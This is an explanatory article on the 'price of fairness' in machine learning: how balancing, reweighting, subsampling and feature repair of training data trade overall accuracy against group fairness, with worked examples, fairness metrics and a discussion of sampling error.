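# The price of fairness in data repair: how much overall accuracy is lost when under-represented groups are balanced

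## What does it mean to balance a training set, and why might it cost accuracy?

Balancing a training set means changing the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that different groups of people have more equal shares or weight. Developers do this because a model trained mostly on one group often makes more mistakes on the others. Balancing can help an under-represented group but still reduce the model's accuracy across the whole population. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the price of fairness. It is sometimes large, sometimes zero and sometimes negative, which means overall accuracy improves.

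Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to the underlying problem in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, as *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) traces the failure to imbalanced training data and to the way companies evaluated their products. Five commercial speech recognition programs showed a similar gap, making on average 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. After *Gender Shades*, companies collected more images of the people their products had served badly. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) notes that this often raised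 overall accuracy too.

### Training data, groups and standard training

A training set is a collection of examples, each pairing features (such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application) with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Developers keep other labelled examples out of training to use as a test set. Accuracy is the fraction of test examples on which the model's prediction matches the label. Many tasks have only two labels, and researchers call one positive, usually the one that brings a loan, a job or a diagnosis.

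A group is a part of the population defined by an attribute such as sex, age or language, and its share is the fraction of a dataset or population that belongs to it. Some research uses finer divisions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) treats each combination of attribute and label as a separate group. One of the datasets it uses is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, on which models learn to recognise blond hair. The training set has 71,629 images of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men, a share of less than 0.9% for the last group.

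The target population is the people on whom the model will be used, and its group shares may differ from those in the training set. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare risk model trained on records from academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the region the model will serve. A group can thus be scarce in the data because it is rare in the target population or because data collection missed many of its members, and balancing affects overall accuracy quite differently in these two cases.

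Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training set from a family of possible models. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Every example counts equally in the average, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight.

Minimizing average loss can hurt a group with few training examples. If the features point to different answers in different groups, a single model achieves the lowest average loss by fitting the majority well and the minority poorly. With few examples from a group, the model's predictions for it also depend heavily on which examples are in the training set. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, identifies this instability, called variance, as one source of unequal error rates and recommends collecting more targeted samples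 where it dominates. A scarce group may also suffer from a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but fails for some groups. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A model can lower its average loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, but it will then tend to misclassify blond men.

Under-representation often harms a group, but far from always. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all examples of a disadvantaged group from the training data in eight test cases, left the test sets intact, and compared how often the models correctly identified positive examples in each group. Even when the disadvantaged group was absent from training, the gap between groups grew significantly in only two of the eight cases. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025)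 proposes an explanation for why a group's share of the training data is crucial in some tasks and irrelevant in others.

### Overall accuracy as an average over groups

Overall accuracy is the fraction of correct predictions across the target population. If every person belongs to exactly one group, it equals the average of the group accuracies, with each group weighted by its share:

overall accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy on group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy on group 2) + …

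Rolf and colleagues state the same identity for expected loss, and it follows from counting. For example, if a model from standard training is right for 95% of 900 people in a majority and 70% of 100 people in a minority, it gives 855 correct answers in the majority and 70 in the minority. That is 925 correct answers for 1,000 people, an overall accuracy of 92.5%.

Now suppose the developers repair the training set and train again. Repair A produces a model with 94% accuracy on the majority and 80% on the minority. That makes 846 + 80 = 926 correct answers, or 92.6%, so the repair does not lower overall accuracy. Repair B produces a model with 90% accuracy on the majority and 85% on the minority. That makes 810 + 85 = 895 correct answers, or 89.5%, which is 3 percentage points below the starting model because the repair corrects 15 mistakes in the minority but adds 45 in the majority.

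When the majority group has a 90% share and the minority 10%, each point of accuracy lost on the majority cancels nine points gained on the minority. Repair A loses one point on the majority and gains ten on the minority, so overall accuracy rises by 0.1 points. Repair B loses five and gains fifteen, so overall accuracy falls by 3 points. For the same reason, a method can reach high average accuracy while its accuracy on minority groups is low, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) warns. If the population had the same group shares as CelebA's training set, a model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one point of overall accuracy.

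The result also depends on which population's group shares are used as weights. If the minority made up 30% of the target population, as in the healthcare example, and the group accuracies stayed the same, the original model would score 87.5%, repair A 89.8% and repair B 88.5%. Repair B would then raise average accuracy by one point instead of lowering it by three. Published figures for "average accuracy" do not all use the same weights, so comparing them can be misleading. *Change is Hard* (2023) computes the average over all test samples, whereas *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights the groups by their sizes in the training data.

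### Equal numbers, equal accuracy and equal decisions

Because overall accuracy hides small groups, researchers report other measures beside it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model serves least well. The accuracy gap is the difference between the accuracies of two groups, or between the best-served and the worst-served group where there are more. Group-balanced accuracy gives every group the same weight, whatever its share of the population. In the running example the minority is always the worst-served group:

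| Model | Majority accuracy | Worst-group (minority) accuracy | Accuracy gap | Overall accuracy | Group-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Repair A | 94% | 80% | 14 points | 92.6% | 87.0% |
| Repair B | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Repair B ranks first on every measure except majority accuracy and overall accuracy, where it ranks last. Choosing between the repairs raises the ethical question of how much the people in each group should count.

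Other measures are based on the decisions that people receive. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. It resembles a stricter form of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". As *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) explains, that rule requires the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity, which applies only to people whose true label is positive. For a lender, this means that people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but approval rates among people who would default can differ.

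Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 would repay in one group and 30 in the other. A group's base rate is the fraction of its members whose true label is positive, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. A lender with perfect foresight approves the 90 people who would repay. This satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, because the approval rates are also 60% and 30%. Unequal base rates are common in the datasets fairness researchers use. Ceccon and colleagues report that in Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the positive label, which is an income above $50,000.

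Demographic parity can also hold when decisions are much less accurate for one group than for another. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group, and that this can happen naturally when training data for one group are missing. Suppose half of each group would repay. If the lender approves exactly those applicants in one group and a random half of the other, both groups have a 50% approval rate, but accuracy is 100% in the first and about 50% in the second.

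Equal numbers in the training data do not guarantee equal accuracy or equal rates of positive predictions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. They removed images until men and women appeared about equally often with each object, then trained a model to recognise the objects. They trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the first model's outputs alone, and compared its accuracy with that expected if the first model were equally accurate but made only random mistakes. The second program exceeded this baseline by 9.9 percentage points with the original data and 10.4 with the balanced data. They attribute this to unlabelled cues in the photographs. For example, a dataset may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in cooking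 scenes, and more often beside women, the model can still associate women with cooking.

### Ways to repair a training set

Data repair is any change to the training set meant to reduce differences in how a model treats groups. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on making classifiers fairer and found 123 that work on the training data. Others change the training procedure or adjust the model's predictions afterwards.

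Suppose a training set has 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority examples. Discarding, or subsampling, deletes 8,000 majority examples so that the groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps all 10,000 and counts each minority example nine times as heavily. Duplicating minority examples can have a similar effect. Collecting means finding more real minority examples, and synthesising means creating artificial ones. SMOTE, a popular synthesising method, generates new data points near existing minority examples.

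Two other kinds of data repair don't count as balancing because they leave the group sizes unchanged. Relabelling changes some of the answers in the training set. In a technique called "massaging", a ranking program finds examples close to the line between a positive and a negative prediction, and the developer switches the labels of some of them, typically equal numbers in each direction. Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small. The other kind of repair alters the features, which are the model's inputs. One version shifts the values of a feature, such as a test score, until the groups have similar distributions, but preserves the order of people within each group.

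### Where the cost comes from

Standard training aims to minimise average loss. If each group's share of the training data matches its share of the target population, and the data are plentiful, no other way of choosing a model from the same family can achieve a lower average loss. The same usually holds for accuracy, but not always, because loss is only a proxy for the number of mistakes. Giving the minority extra weight therefore tends to reduce overall accuracy. This is consistent with the experiments in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023), where standard training had the best average accuracy on almost all the datasets but much lower worst-group accuracy than methods designed to protect small groups.

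Discarding data also leaves the model with less to learn from. When Wang and colleagues balanced COCO, the number of training images fell from 22,826 to 6,156. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, dropped from 53.8 to 42.9 on the same test set.

A more recent attempt to balance a face dataset appears to have lost much less accuracy. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, combined images from several collections into a dataset with more even shares across age, race and gender. Compared with a model trained on FairFace, one of the existing collections, the new model correctly classified 72.1% of Black women instead of 65.0%. Its rate fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for white women and from 75.8% to 73.5% for Black men. Overall accuracy was slightly lower. However, each model was tested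 on a held-out part of its own dataset, so the overall figures average over different mixes of people, and some or all of the small drop could come from the change in test faces.

The argument that balancing must reduce overall accuracy depends on conditions that do not always hold. Group shares in the training data may differ from those in the target population, in which case standard training minimises the wrong average error, and giving more weight to an under-represented group can correct this. Because training sets are finite, a few more examples may also improve accuracy for a scarce group enough to outweigh a small loss elsewhere, as under repair A. Collecting new data for one group, unlike discarding examples from the others, adds information without removing any. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness then often requires spending more on data collection and model development, but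 need not reduce accuracy.

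## How is the price of fairness defined and measured?

The term "price of fairness" comes from research on dividing scarce resources. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced it in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), with air traffic in the United States as their leading example. When bad weather disrupts flights, the Federal Aviation Administration has to reschedule them. Researchers had found ways to calculate the schedule with the lowest total cost of delay, but most of their proposals went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. A schedule that treats the airlines fairly usually costs more in total, and the price of fairness measures how much more.

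### Dividing resources among players

In their model, a central decision maker divides resources among a number of players. Each possible division gives every player a utility, which is a number for how much that player gains. The most efficient division has the largest total utility, and the price of fairness is the fraction of that total lost under a fair division:

price of fairness = (largest total utility − total utility of the fair division) ÷ largest total utility

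The result lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what counts as fair. Bertsimas and colleagues studied two rules. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off player's utility as high as possible, then the second-worst-off player's, and so on. A division is proportionally fair if switching to any other division would make the players' percentage changes in utility add up to zero or less.

One example is a communication network with three links in a row, each able to carry one unit of data. Three users need one link each, and two others need all three links. The largest possible total is 3 units, reached when each one-link user gets a whole link and the three-link users get nothing. Under max-min fairness, all five users get a third of a unit, for a total of 5/3. The price of fairness is the loss as a share of the largest total, (3 − 5/3)/3, or about 44%.

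No problem of this kind with five players has a higher price of max-min fairness. For *n* players, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the price is at most 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under max-min fairness and at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness:

| Players | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
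| 4 | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |

Both limits approach 100% as the number of players grows. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) reports that the original work verified the max-min limit for any number of players, and the proportional limit when that number is a perfect square.

The limits in the table rest on two main assumptions. First, every player could reach the same maximum utility if the decision maker cared about nobody else. If one of two players can instead gain at most a fifth of what the other can, the limit for max-min fairness rises from 11% to 47%. Second, the set of achievable utilities must be convex, which means that a mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible, for instance by tossing a coin between them. Without convexity, a decision maker might, for example, only be able to give everything to one player, who then gets a utility of 1, or split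 the resources so that each player gets 0.01. Max-min fairness requires the split, so the price is 98% even with two players.

If we treat groups as players and each group's accuracy as its utility, max-min fairness means making worst-group accuracy as high as possible. The limits in the table do not apply to overall accuracy, because overall accuracy weights groups by their shares of the population, while total utility counts each player equally, and because a given family of models may not be convex. For algorithms that select people, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines the price as the largest fraction of utility lost in any instance of its selection problem, and proves that this price can come arbitrarily close to 1, even when the two groups are almost identical.

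### The definition for predictive models

In machine learning, researchers often define the price as a difference instead of a fraction. The definition in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* uses a model's risk, which is its expected loss on the target population. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, the risk is the error rate, or 100% minus overall accuracy. The developer also needs a measure of unfairness and a tolerance, written ε, for how much of it is acceptable. For demographic parity, unfairness could be the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The price is then:

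price of fairness at ε = (lowest risk among models with unfairness of at most ε) − (lowest risk among all models)

Both terms refer to the same family of models and the same target population. The price cannot be negative, because the models that meet the tolerance are a subset of that family, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model in the whole family. The price is zero if the most accurate model already meets the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance can only remove models from the subset, so it can raise the price but never lower it, as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) points out.

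Suppose the family consisted only of the three models from the earlier example, standard training and repairs A and B, and unfairness were the accuracy gap between the majority and the minority. Repair A has the highest overall accuracy, 92.6%, with a gap of 14 points, so the price is zero for any tolerance of 14 points or more. With a tolerance of 5 points, only repair B qualifies. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, so the price is 3.1 points.

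In practice, researchers do not know the best possible model. They compare a repaired model with a baseline, usually one from standard training, and this measured difference can be negative. Repair A makes 0.1 points fewer errors than standard training, although the price at its level of fairness is zero. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* splits the measured difference in error into three parts:

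measured difference = (repaired model's risk − lowest risk within the tolerance) + price of fairness + (lowest risk of all − baseline's risk)

The first part is zero or positive, because a model trained on limited data is usually less accurate than the best one within the tolerance. The last part is zero or negative, because the baseline usually falls short of the best available model too. The sum is 0 + 3.1 − 0.1 = 3.0 points for repair B and 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 points for repair A. A measured gain in accuracy therefore means that the baseline was not the best available model, and the size of the gain depends on the choice of baseline. Both measured and theoretical prices assume that the labels are correct, which may not be true.

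### Ratios and comparisons between datasets

A difference in risk is hard to compare between tasks with different scales, such as predicting crime rates and predicting whether someone will repay a debt. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, therefore divided one risk by the other. They started from the model with the lowest average squared error and recorded how unfair it was. They then looked for the most accurate model with at most a fraction α of that unfairness:

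price at α = (lowest error with at most α times the original unfairness) ÷ (lowest error without a limit)

A price of 1 means the improvement in fairness does not increase the error, and a price of 1.2 means it increases the error by 20%. At α = 0.5, the model must remove half of the original unfairness.

The measure of unfairness is based on how far apart the model's predictions are for pairs of people, one from each group, who have similar true outcomes. The individual version counts every difference. In the group version, differences in opposite directions can cancel out, so a model may overrate some members of a group if it underrates others.

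Berk and colleagues tried this on six datasets, using simple linear and logistic models. On COMPAS, which concerns reoffending among people convicted in a Florida county, and on a dataset of prison sentences, even strict fairness limits raised the error only mildly. On Communities and Crime, which concerns local rates of violent crime, and on a dataset of law students taking the bar exam, the error rose steadily as the limit tightened. Other comparisons also gave mixed results. Using one model for both groups instead of a separate model for each significantly raised the price of group fairness on the law school data, but substantially lowered the price of individual fairness on the Adult income data. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the domain.

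These ratios are hard to compare across datasets because the unfairness limit is relative to each dataset's starting point, so half of a large unfairness may still exceed all of a small one. A low price can also mean that the features were not very informative. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no unfairness on these measures, so the price can never exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by that of the unrestricted model. If the unrestricted model is only slightly better than a constant, the price will be low however strict the limit is.

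The choice of formula also changes how large a loss appears. Repair B lowers overall accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5%, which can be expressed as a loss of 3 percentage points, a 3.2% drop in correct predictions, or a 40% increase in errors.

### The accuracy–fairness frontier

A single price describes one level of fairness. To see the whole range, researchers plot each model's overall accuracy against its unfairness. A model is on the accuracy–fairness frontier if every model that does better on one measure does worse on the other. In the three-model example, repairs A and B are on the frontier, but standard training is not, because repair A is both more accurate and fairer. The price at any tolerance is the drop in accuracy from the most accurate model on the graph to the most accurate model within that tolerance.

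One way to trace such a curve is to add a penalty for unfairness to the model's usual loss and gradually increase the penalty's weight, as Berk and colleagues did. With a weight of zero they got the most accurate model, and with a very large weight they got one that predicts the same value for everyone.

A data repair with adjustable strength can also produce a curve. The developer repairs the data by 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, trains or tests a model at each strength, and plots the results. The curve shows whether the last improvements in fairness reduce accuracy more than the first ones, which comparing only the two endpoints would hide. It describes only that repair. Another method may produce a more accurate model at the same level of fairness, in which case the curve lies below the frontier.

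Comparisons between repairs are most informative at equal fairness. Otherwise, a repair may look cheap only because it changed very little.

### Feature repair: moving groups towards a common distribution

Feature repair is a good illustration because its strength is easy to adjust. It changes the features so that they reveal less about a person's group. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, developed a version with US discrimination law in mind. Under that law, a selection process that appears neutral can still have a "disparate impact" if its outcomes differ widely between groups. They measured this with the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive decisions, which the four-fifths rule requires to be at least 0.8. If nobody can work out a person's group from the features, no model that uses only those features can produce very different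 rates.

Their method repairs one feature at a time. It ranks people within their own group and replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution that lies between those of the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so after full repair both have 625 points. The order within each group stays the same, so an employer can still pick the strongest candidates from each.

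In partial repair, each value moves only part of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

In geometric repair, λ is the strength of the repair, from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, the man's score rises from 500 to 562.5 and the woman's falls from 750 to 687.5.

Feldman and colleagues repaired several datasets in steps of 0.1 and measured performance by averaging the accuracy on people with positive labels and the accuracy on people with negative labels. Unlike overall accuracy, this measure counts both labels equally, so random guessing scores 50%. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, full repair lowered the score from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants divided into those under and over 25, it lowered the score from about 72% to 50%, which left the model with essentially no predictive value. The researchers suspected that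 the difference between the datasets came from the decisions recorded in the data, and other fairness methods lost accuracy in a similar way on German Credit.

Stronger repair does not always bring more equality, since some partial repairs gave the minority a higher rate of positive decisions than the majority. When Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult dataset for sex and race together, the loss was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for each alone. They attributed this partly to the dataset's size, which left enough people in each combined group.

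#### Repairing a random fraction of people

Geometric repair can move two groups closer together without making them harder to tell apart, a weakness described in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018). Suppose a feature lies between 2 and 3 for everyone in one group and between −3 and −2 for everyone in the other. After 80% of the repair, the ranges are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0. They still do not overlap, so a model can identify each person's group as easily as before.

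Their alternative, random repair, fully repairs each person's features with probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. At λ = 0.8, about 80% of each group follows the common distribution exactly, and only the remaining 20% have features that can reveal their group. For a fixed model, the expected error is (1 − λ) times the error on the original data plus λ times the error on fully repaired data. A drawback is that two people with identical records may receive different decisions because the repair is random.

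Del Barrio and colleagues tested both methods on Adult, using five numerical features and sex as the protected attribute. They trained two models on 27,325 unrepaired examples and then repaired only the features of the 2,500 test cases. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, misclassified 20.64% of the original test cases, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 16.80%. Both models gave women positive predictions about half as often as men.

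Full repair made the rates equal. Repairing all five features jointly raised the error of logistic regression by 0.13 points and that of the random forest by 3.65 points. This version used optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Repairing one feature at a time, as Feldman and colleagues did, raised the errors by 0.68 and 4.72 points, respectively.

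| Source | Data and model | Measure | Before | After full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Adult, support vector machine | Average accuracy over the two labels | about 74% | about 72% |
| Feldman and colleagues | German Credit, support vector machine | Average accuracy over the two labels | about 72% | about 50% |
| del Barrio and colleagues | Adult, logistic regression | Overall accuracy | 79.36% | 79.23% |
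| del Barrio and colleagues | Adult, random forest | Overall accuracy | 83.20% | 79.55% |

The two models in the last rows ended up with almost the same accuracy. The random forest had a much higher price of fairness because it lost nearly all of its initial advantage. Neither model was retrained on repaired data, so the result might differ if a developer also repairs the training set.

Del Barrio and colleagues also looked for how much partial repair was needed to bring the ratio of positive rates to 0.8, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Random repair to this level added less error than full joint repair, but geometric repair added more. For logistic regression, random repair reached this level at λ = 0.3 and added 0.04 points of error, while geometric repair needed λ = 0.55 and added 0.72 points. For the random forest, both methods needed λ = 0.5, and random repair added 2.47 points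 while geometric repair added 3.96.

#### Repair when a group is scarce

Feature repair relies on an estimate of how each group's features are distributed. Under-represented groups have small samples, so their estimates are poor and the repair may work badly for them. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, address this by collecting examples from each subgroup until a new one barely changes the estimate. The number of examples then depends on how complicated a subgroup's distribution is, not on how common the subgroup is. They also repair the data separately within categories such as education level, which removes differences between men and women with similar education but keeps differences between education levels.

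In simulations, the repair worked equally well whether one category made up 2.5% or half of the population. A version without the rule for when to stop collecting did much worse. On Adult, geometric repair made one feature, capital losses, about three times as dependent on sex as before, whereas the new method reduced the dependence by almost half.

Langbridge and colleagues measured "damage", which is how far the repaired distribution departs from the original, rather than lost accuracy. In a simulation with unequal subgroups, damage was 0.399 for their method and 0.394 for geometric repair, a difference well within the variation between runs, although their method removed far more of the dependence on group. A third method had lower damage, 0.307, but left the most dependence. Damage is at best a rough guide to the price of fairness, because the loss of accuracy also depends on how much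 the changed features affect predictions.

### Sampling error

Some of the prices above are fractions of a percentage point, and a test set may be too small to measure them. If a model is right for a fraction *p* of a group and the test set contains *n* of its members, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. At 80% accuracy with 100 test cases, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 72% to 88%. A price of 1 point is too small to distinguish from sampling error in a group of this size. Halving the standard error requires four times as many test cases, so reducing it to 1 point would require 1,600.

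Overall accuracy can be measured more precisely than minority accuracy because it uses the whole test set. In the running example, which has 900 majority and 100 minority test cases, the standard error under standard training is about 0.8 points for overall accuracy but 4.6 points for minority accuracy. Researchers can therefore know fairly well how much a repair reduces overall accuracy and still be unsure how much it helps the minority. If they tested standard training and repair A on different people, even repair A's 10-point gain for the minority would be within the margin of error.

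Worst-group accuracy can also make it look as if a model serves one group badly when it doesn't. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test cases. By chance, some groups will score below 80% and others above, and the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average.

#### Paired comparison

Testing both models on the same people removes much of the noise, because differences in how hard people are to classify affect both models alike. Only people whom one model classifies correctly and the other incorrectly contribute to the difference in accuracy. If *d* is the number of such people among *n* test cases, the standard error of the difference is roughly √*d* ÷ *n*.

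Suppose repair A corrects 12 of the original model's mistakes among 100 minority test cases and adds 2 new ones. Accuracy on these cases rises by 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.7, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But 100 cases would be too few to detect a price of 1 point. If both models were tested on the same cases and disagreed on 5% of them, about 2,000 cases would be needed for a 1-point difference to be twice its standard error. If the models were tested on separate sets and were each about 80% accurate, each set would need about 12,800 cases.

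In del Barrio and colleagues' results, full repair lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.13 points, or about three of the 2,500 test cases. That is too few to rule out a price of zero, even in a paired comparison. The random forest lost 3.65 points, or about 91 cases. That loss would be about three times its standard error even if the original and repaired versions had made their mistakes on entirely different cases, which would give the largest possible standard error.

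#### Repeated runs

A paired comparison shows whether one trained model is better than another, but not whether the repair usually has that effect. Results also vary with which examples are in the training set, with random choices during training and, for some repairs, with which examples are changed. Researchers can estimate this variation by repeating the whole procedure, using the same data splits for the repaired and unrepaired models each time, and reporting the average difference and its spread. Del Barrio and colleagues ran random repair 100 times and averaged the results.

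Averaging 100 runs on a fixed test set with 100 minority cases does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only those 100 people. Cross-validation helps by dividing the data into, for example, five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. Each minority example is then tested once, so a dataset with 500 of them provides 500 test cases instead of 100. But the five models share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent, and treating them as independent makes the price of fairness look more certain than it is.

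## What does it cost to discard, duplicate or reweight examples?

Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting all give small groups more influence on training without requiring new data. On the most common benchmarks, these methods have lowered overall accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 7 points. Part of that range is due to how much data the method discards, and much of the rest is due to the model's size and how it is trained.

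### The three methods

Subsampling keeps every example in the smallest group and an equal number of randomly chosen examples from each other group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to train models to recognise blond hair, the smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 images. The balanced set therefore has 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the original 162,770. It keeps only 6% of the blond women and about 2% of the non-blond men and women.

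Oversampling draws repeatedly from each smaller group until it matches the largest. CelebA would grow to 4 × 71,629 = 286,516 entries, with each blond man appearing about 52 times. This discards nothing, but the copies contain no new information.

Reweighting leaves the training set alone and multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

weight = number of examples ÷ (number of groups × number of examples in this group)

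Reweighting 900 majority and 100 minority examples to balance the groups gives each majority example a weight of 1,000/(2 × 900) = 0.56 and each minority example a weight of 1,000/(2 × 100) = 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. Kumar and Rose (2026) show in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* that oversampling and reweighting have the same expected objective, the equally weighted average of the group losses. Subsampling estimates the same objective from fewer examples.

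### Effective sample size

When a few examples carry much of the weight, the average loss depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the training set. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. If the weights add up to 1, it is:

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The formula assumes that losses have the same variance in every group. The variance of a weighted average is then the variance of a single loss times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/*n* when all *n* weights are equal.

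In the example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, each majority example has a weight of 0.5/900 and each minority example 0.5/100. The squared weights add up to 0.25/900 + 0.25/100 = 0.00278, so the effective sample size is 360. Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample size by 64% from the original 1,000, and subsampling, which keeps 200 examples, reduces it by 80%. For CelebA, the effective sample size is about 20,200 with reweighting and 5,548 with subsampling.

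When two groups are weighted equally, the effective sample size can never exceed four times the size of the smaller group, which limits how much extra majority data can help. If the smaller group has 100 examples, increasing the majority from 900 to 9,000 raises the effective sample size only from 360 to 396. Weighting the groups only partway toward equality reduces the effective sample size less, which is the idea behind shrinkage weighting.

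Balancing many groups can drastically reduce the effective sample size. One of the hospital datasets that Kumar and Rose used has 40,178 hospitalisations of heart-failure patients in six racial and ethnic groups, from 29,614 for white patients down to 45 for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Giving each group equal total weight would reduce the effective sample size to about 1,140. Oversampling the smallest group to match the largest would repeat each of its 45 hospitalisations about 658 times.

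By this measure subsampling should always do worse than reweighting. In experiments with large neural networks it has often done better.

### Spurious cues and memorisation

Waterbirds, a dataset built to study spurious cues, consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

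Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined models large enough to fit every training example. Such a model can rely on a spurious cue and memorise the exceptions, or rely on the features that determine the label and memorise the examples where those features are unclear. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training tends towards whichever solution requires less memorising, and proved a version of this for a simplified linear model.

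Suppose a training set has 3,000 examples. The cue fails for 300 of them, and the real features are too noisy to classify 16%, or 480. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise 300 examples, while one that relies on the real features has to memorise 480, so the model learns the cue and misclassifies new members of the small groups. Subsampling the data leaves 300 examples where the cue works and 300 where it fails. Relying on the cue still means memorising 300, but relying on the real features now means memorising only about 96.

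Reweighting does not change these counts. Once a model fits every example almost perfectly, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying them by different weights makes little difference. Reweighting has more effect on a small model because it cannot memorise the exceptions. If the exceptions carry a large weight, relying on the cue produces a high training loss.

In simulations with 3,000 examples and a 90% majority, the best reweighted small model misclassified 28.5% of the group it did worst on, while very large reweighted models misclassified about 55%. The large models did better than all the small ones when the groups were equal in size, and they also did better when noise replaced the spurious cue.

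#### Where the boundary falls

Discarding data can help even without a spurious cue. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear models that separate the training examples of two classes with the widest possible margin. With one feature, the boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes. Its position therefore depends only on the most extreme example in each class, which usually lies further from the class average in a larger sample.

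Suppose 10,000 majority examples follow a normal distribution centred 3.3 standard deviations to the left of zero, and 100 minority examples follow one centred 3.3 to the right. By symmetry, a boundary at zero gives both classes the same error rate. But the most extreme of 10,000 values typically lies 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 2.51 for 100 values. The rightmost majority example is then at 0.55 and the leftmost minority example at 0.79, so the boundary midway between them falls at 0.67, on the minority's side.

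With that boundary, the model misclassifies 0.43% of new minority cases and 0.004% of new majority cases. Subsampling the majority to 100 examples moves the boundary back to about zero, where both error rates are 0.05%. This cuts the minority's error rate by almost nine-tenths, but raises overall error from 0.008% to 0.048% if the target population has the original shares.

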